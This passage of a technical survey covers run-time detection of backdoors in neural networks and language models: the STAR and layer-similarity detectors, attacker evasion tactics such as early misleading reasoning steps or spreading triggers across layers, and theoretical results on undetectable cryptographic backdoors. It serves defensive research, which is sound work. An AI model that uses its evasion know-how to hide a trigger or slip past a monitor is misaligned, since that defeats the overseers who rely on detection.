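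The researchers tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, STAR detected at least 98.9% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. With larger models, it did worse on some problems. On Qwen3 32B, it detected only 66% of one attack on a letter-manipulation task. Some results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, are inconsistent. One entry lists a detection rate of 99.4% at a 5% false-positive rate and an AUROC of 0.827, but that detection rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.94.

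STAR computes its score without a clean set, but a defender still needs clean examples to choose a good threshold. On mathematics problems with Qwen3 8B, STAR detected one attack with an AUROC of 0.9997 but an F1 score of only 0.61 at the default threshold. A likely reason for false alarms is that normal reasoning also repeats names and numbers from the prompt, which would be improbable without it.

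Park and colleagues also tried to evade STAR by placing the misleading step at the start of the reasoning, because the running total skips the first ten tokens. This usually made the attack much less successful. But on one set of questions with Qwen3 32B, attack success rose by 3 percentage points while the detection rate fell from 100% to 25%.

They did not test backdoors planted during training, although they expect the same principle to apply. A backdoor that produces a very short reply could evade the default version of STAR, because the reply would end before the running total begins.

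STAR is relatively fast because it needs only one more pass through the model after the reasoning is complete. On mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, this took 0.21 seconds, compared with 8.95 for ONION. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer (*When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, 2026), took 1.15 seconds.

### Changes from one layer to the next

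Another way to avoid picking a layer is to measure how much the activations change between layers. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* applies this to models that process images and text. The backdoor adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer whenever a trigger appears in the text. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the activations at each pair of consecutive layers, and this similarity is normally high.

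Suppose the activations normally change from (10, 0) to (10, 1) at some layer, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.995. If the backdoor adds (0, 5), the second vector becomes (10, 6) and the similarity falls to 0.857. This drop can stand out even if the new vector is within the normal range for that layer.

The detector fits an isolation forest to these similarities for clean inputs. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that it can isolate in few splits as anomalous. On BLIP, a model that matches images with text, the detector used 12 features and caught 92.4% of triggered inputs, with a false-positive rate of 9.9%. It did better on the larger Qwen3-VL, where it used 108 features, three for each of 36 layer transitions. The three features compared the activations of all tokens together, their average, and those of the last token.

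The two tests also involved different tasks, so they do not show that the additional features caused the improvement. The detector depends on the backdoor making a large change at one layer. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could spread the same change over several layers, so that each similarity stays closer to normal.

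## Limits that no choice of features removes

Every detector described so far misses some triggers, and a better feature space alone would not fix this. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can work without an assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature of an image. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to other images then pushed the trained network towards predicting "cat".

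Some triggers work on classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to output "deer". An attacker could exploit either response.

These examples don't prove a general limit. The argument for one starts from robust statistics, the study of learning from partly corrupted data. Guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the clean data, for instance that they are roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so there is no formal basis for calling a hat foreign and whiskers natural.

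A clean set only partly describes which inputs are normal. If the trigger is a hat and the clean set contains enough hats, a one-class detector learns to accept them, including the attacker's. If the clean set contains no hats, the detector may flag every input with a hat, even when the model has no backdoor.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. The strength of the feature is

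s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more training example. A few extra photographs of a rare dog breed improve recognition of that breed quickly, whereas a few extra photographs with grass in them change little. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to remove the attacker's pattern first.

A successful attack guarantees only that the trigger is strong at some value of k, which may not be the value at which the defender measures it. The values differed in one of eight CIFAR-10 experiments, where 5% of the training images carried the trigger. Models trained on random halves of the data had already fully learned the trigger, so more examples of it had no effect. Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean training images with an AUROC of only 60.9%, which rose to 99.3% when each model was trained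 on 30% of the data. The AUROC was at least 97.0% in the other seven experiments.

These figures come from testing the assumption with the true list of poisoned images, which the actual defence has to search for. After the defence removed the most suspicious images and the researchers retrained the network, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in all eight experiments. With activation clustering, it stayed below 20% in three of them. A method that instead assumes poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones did slightly better than the researchers' defence in six of the eight.

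Estimating strength took 100,000 models per experiment, and it requires the poisoned training set, which a customer with only a finished model doesn't have. The closest substitute at run time is to measure how much part of an input influences the existing model, as attribution maps and MISA's pasting test do. But natural features can also be very influential. The pasting test would probably flag a clean photograph of a tennis ball, because pasting the ball into other images changes the labels the model gives them.

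Each family of features therefore depends on an assumption that its users rarely state:

- **Pixels and frequencies.** The trigger produces values that clean images rarely contain.
- **An independent encoder.** The trigger changes something that the encoder records.
- **Attribution maps.** The trigger's influence differs in size or location from that of natural features.
- **Hidden activations.** Triggered inputs lie apart from clean ones at the layers the defender uses.
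- **Responses to changed inputs.** The trigger and natural features withstand different changes.
- **Responses to changed weights.** The backdoor and clean predictions depend on different weights.

### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats run-time detection as a mathematical game. The model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

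1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*. Here the trigger is a whole input.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

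The defender has a complete description of the function, but no second function to compare it with.

Since x\* comes from D, it has the same distribution as a clean input. A detector that examines only the input, through its pixels, its frequencies or an independent encoder, can therefore do no better than random guessing in this game. All the evidence is in how the function processes the input. An ordinary patch is easier to detect because clean images rarely contain it. The game is closer to attacks that use a natural feature, such as reading glasses, than to patch attacks.

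Drawing the trigger at random restricts the attacker, and defence can be impossible without this restriction. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger x\* before choosing f could pick an original function that outputs 1 at x\* and a backdoored one that outputs 1 at some other random input. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both it would receive a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a guarantee proved in this game doesn't automatically protect against them.

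For a defender with unlimited computing time, the highest achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of outputs. Winning becomes nearly certain only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A richer class makes it easier to change one output and leave the others alone.

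The defence that achieves this bound learns a replacement function from a random sample of the suspect function's outputs, then checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample must be small enough to usually contain no altered inputs. If d is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of about 2,000 contains none at least 80% of the time, and the defender's probability of losing is provably at most about 1.5%.

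The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so the bound is useful only if the altered inputs are extremely rare in clean data. Many triggers meet that condition, but the general algorithm takes exponential time.

### What an efficient defender can achieve

A defender is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length (polynomial time). Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from examples, an efficient defence also exists. The converse fails, at least in an idealised model of computation, where some classes of functions can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

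Decision trees are a simple case. A tree examines one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth t receives a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of them, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves at most about 0.1% of inputs reach a depth of 20 or more. A backdoor that changes the output on only a few inputs must involve a deep leaf in either the original or the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes unusually deep. Depth is a one-dimensional feature space with a proven guarantee, and it describes how the function computed the output.

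Looking for rare values at each gate separately can miss a backdoor in a Boolean formula, which combines bits through AND and OR gates. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input. On random inputs, every gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so the triggered input produces no rare combination at any single gate. An equivalent formula contains an intermediate value that is almost always 0 but becomes 1 on the triggered input. A detector that scores each hidden feature of a network separately could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

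Assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can reliably do noticeably better than a coin toss against every attack on general polynomial-size circuits. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

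This theorem applies even though the defender has the triggered input and a full description of the model. Computing features and running a detector on them is a polynomial-time procedure, so the theorem covers attributions, activations, altered weights and any efficient combination of them. It is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their proof. They also note that detection would be easy for a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function. Information about how a supplier made a model could therefore help a defender detect backdoors that can't be detected efficiently from the finished model alone.

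### Backdoors that inspection of the model cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who inspects a delivered model before any attack. They first prove, assuming only that one-way functions exist, that for any training procedure an attacker can supply a backdoored model that an efficient observer cannot distinguish from a normally trained one by querying it. Reading the weights may reveal that something is wrong, but it does not let an efficient observer without the attacker's key find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

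A second theorem covers observers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattice problems, are hard, no efficient observer can tell whether such a network has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, assuming that sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a direction of unusually high variance that depends on only a few features, is hard.

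Neither theorem rules out run-time detection, because both concern an observer who has no triggered input to examine. In the first construction, examples of triggered inputs don't help an observer create new ones. In the second, a single example is enough to activate the backdoor on any other input, so a defender who recognised a triggered input could use it to confirm that the model was backdoored.

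Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a defender can neutralise some backdoors at run time without detecting them. The defender averages the model's outputs over random points around the input. A trigger that moves the input much less than the averaging distance hardly changes the averaged output. Larger distances protect against larger triggers but reduce accuracy, and the accuracy guarantee assumes that the correct answer itself varies smoothly. The defence does not cover attackers who can make larger changes unnoticed.

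### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

New results in the autumn of 2026 weakened several hardness assumptions, so the theorems need checking against them. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. For formulas with n variables, the main factor in the new algorithm's running time is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

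according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. This is below exponential but far above polynomial, and it does not carry over to all problems in the class NP. The backdoor theorems concern polynomial-time defenders, so the refutation does not contradict the existence of one-way functions.

In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in time n^O(log n), only slightly above polynomial. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that these problems are no longer hard for quantum computers, but that general (unstructured) lattice problems apparently still are. The theorem on random Fourier features relies on the hardness of the general problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*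 (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems built on either structured or unstructured lattices. Other findings strengthened the theoretical case for the systems built on unstructured lattices.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for learning with errors, a closely related problem without special structure. The algorithm's running time of 2^Θ(n / ln ln n) is also far from polynomial.

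The sparse-component assumption is based on the planted clique problem, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm was known as of September 2026 for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

Obfuscation is harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues rely on a 2021 construction that combines several hardness assumptions, and CIRG's assessment does not cover that construction. None of these autumn results refutes it, but they leave the negative theorem for circuits resting on less certain assumptions than the theorems that need only one-way functions.

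### What control of training changes

An attacker who can only poison training data cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. This limit does not apply to an attacker who supplies a finished model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggered or clean, could run the same procedure and obtain a recogniser too.

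Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed near 50%, even with 10,000 triggered examples. For three published text attacks, based on sentence structure, style and word statistics, the two sides differed by at most 2 percentage points on average.

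A one-class defender has no labelled examples of backdoored inputs. Kaneko tried to obtain them by searching for text that makes the model give the attacker's response. The search worked well for triggers made of one or two required strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and usually failed for ten. It also used the attacker's exact response, which a defender would not normally know.

Kaneko's proof does not cover attackers who set weights directly, choose the random numbers used in training or optimise poisoned inputs against a secret. The known cryptographic backdoors use these methods. An attacker who controls training can also make triggered inputs resemble clean ones if they know the feature space in advance, as was done with a language model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. A high detection rate against data poisoning is therefore weak evidence that a detector will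 work on a model from an untrusted supplier.

To take back some of that control, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer require a proof that the supplier ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, with random numbers the supplier could not choose. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than training alone. The approach also works only if the customer can specify the algorithm, which is difficult for someone who is paying for the supplier's expertise.

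Otherwise, the defender can test feature spaces that the attacker did not shape, such as those of an independent encoder or a classifier the defender trained. Adding features from the suspect model catches some of the triggers that look normal in these spaces, especially if the detectors fail in different cases. The weak correlation between activation-based and attribution-based detectors on language models suggests they might. The attacker would then have to make triggered inputs look normal in several spaces at once. Experiments would have to show whether that is much harder, and a realistic test would let the attacker train against all the combined feature spaces that depend on the suspect model.
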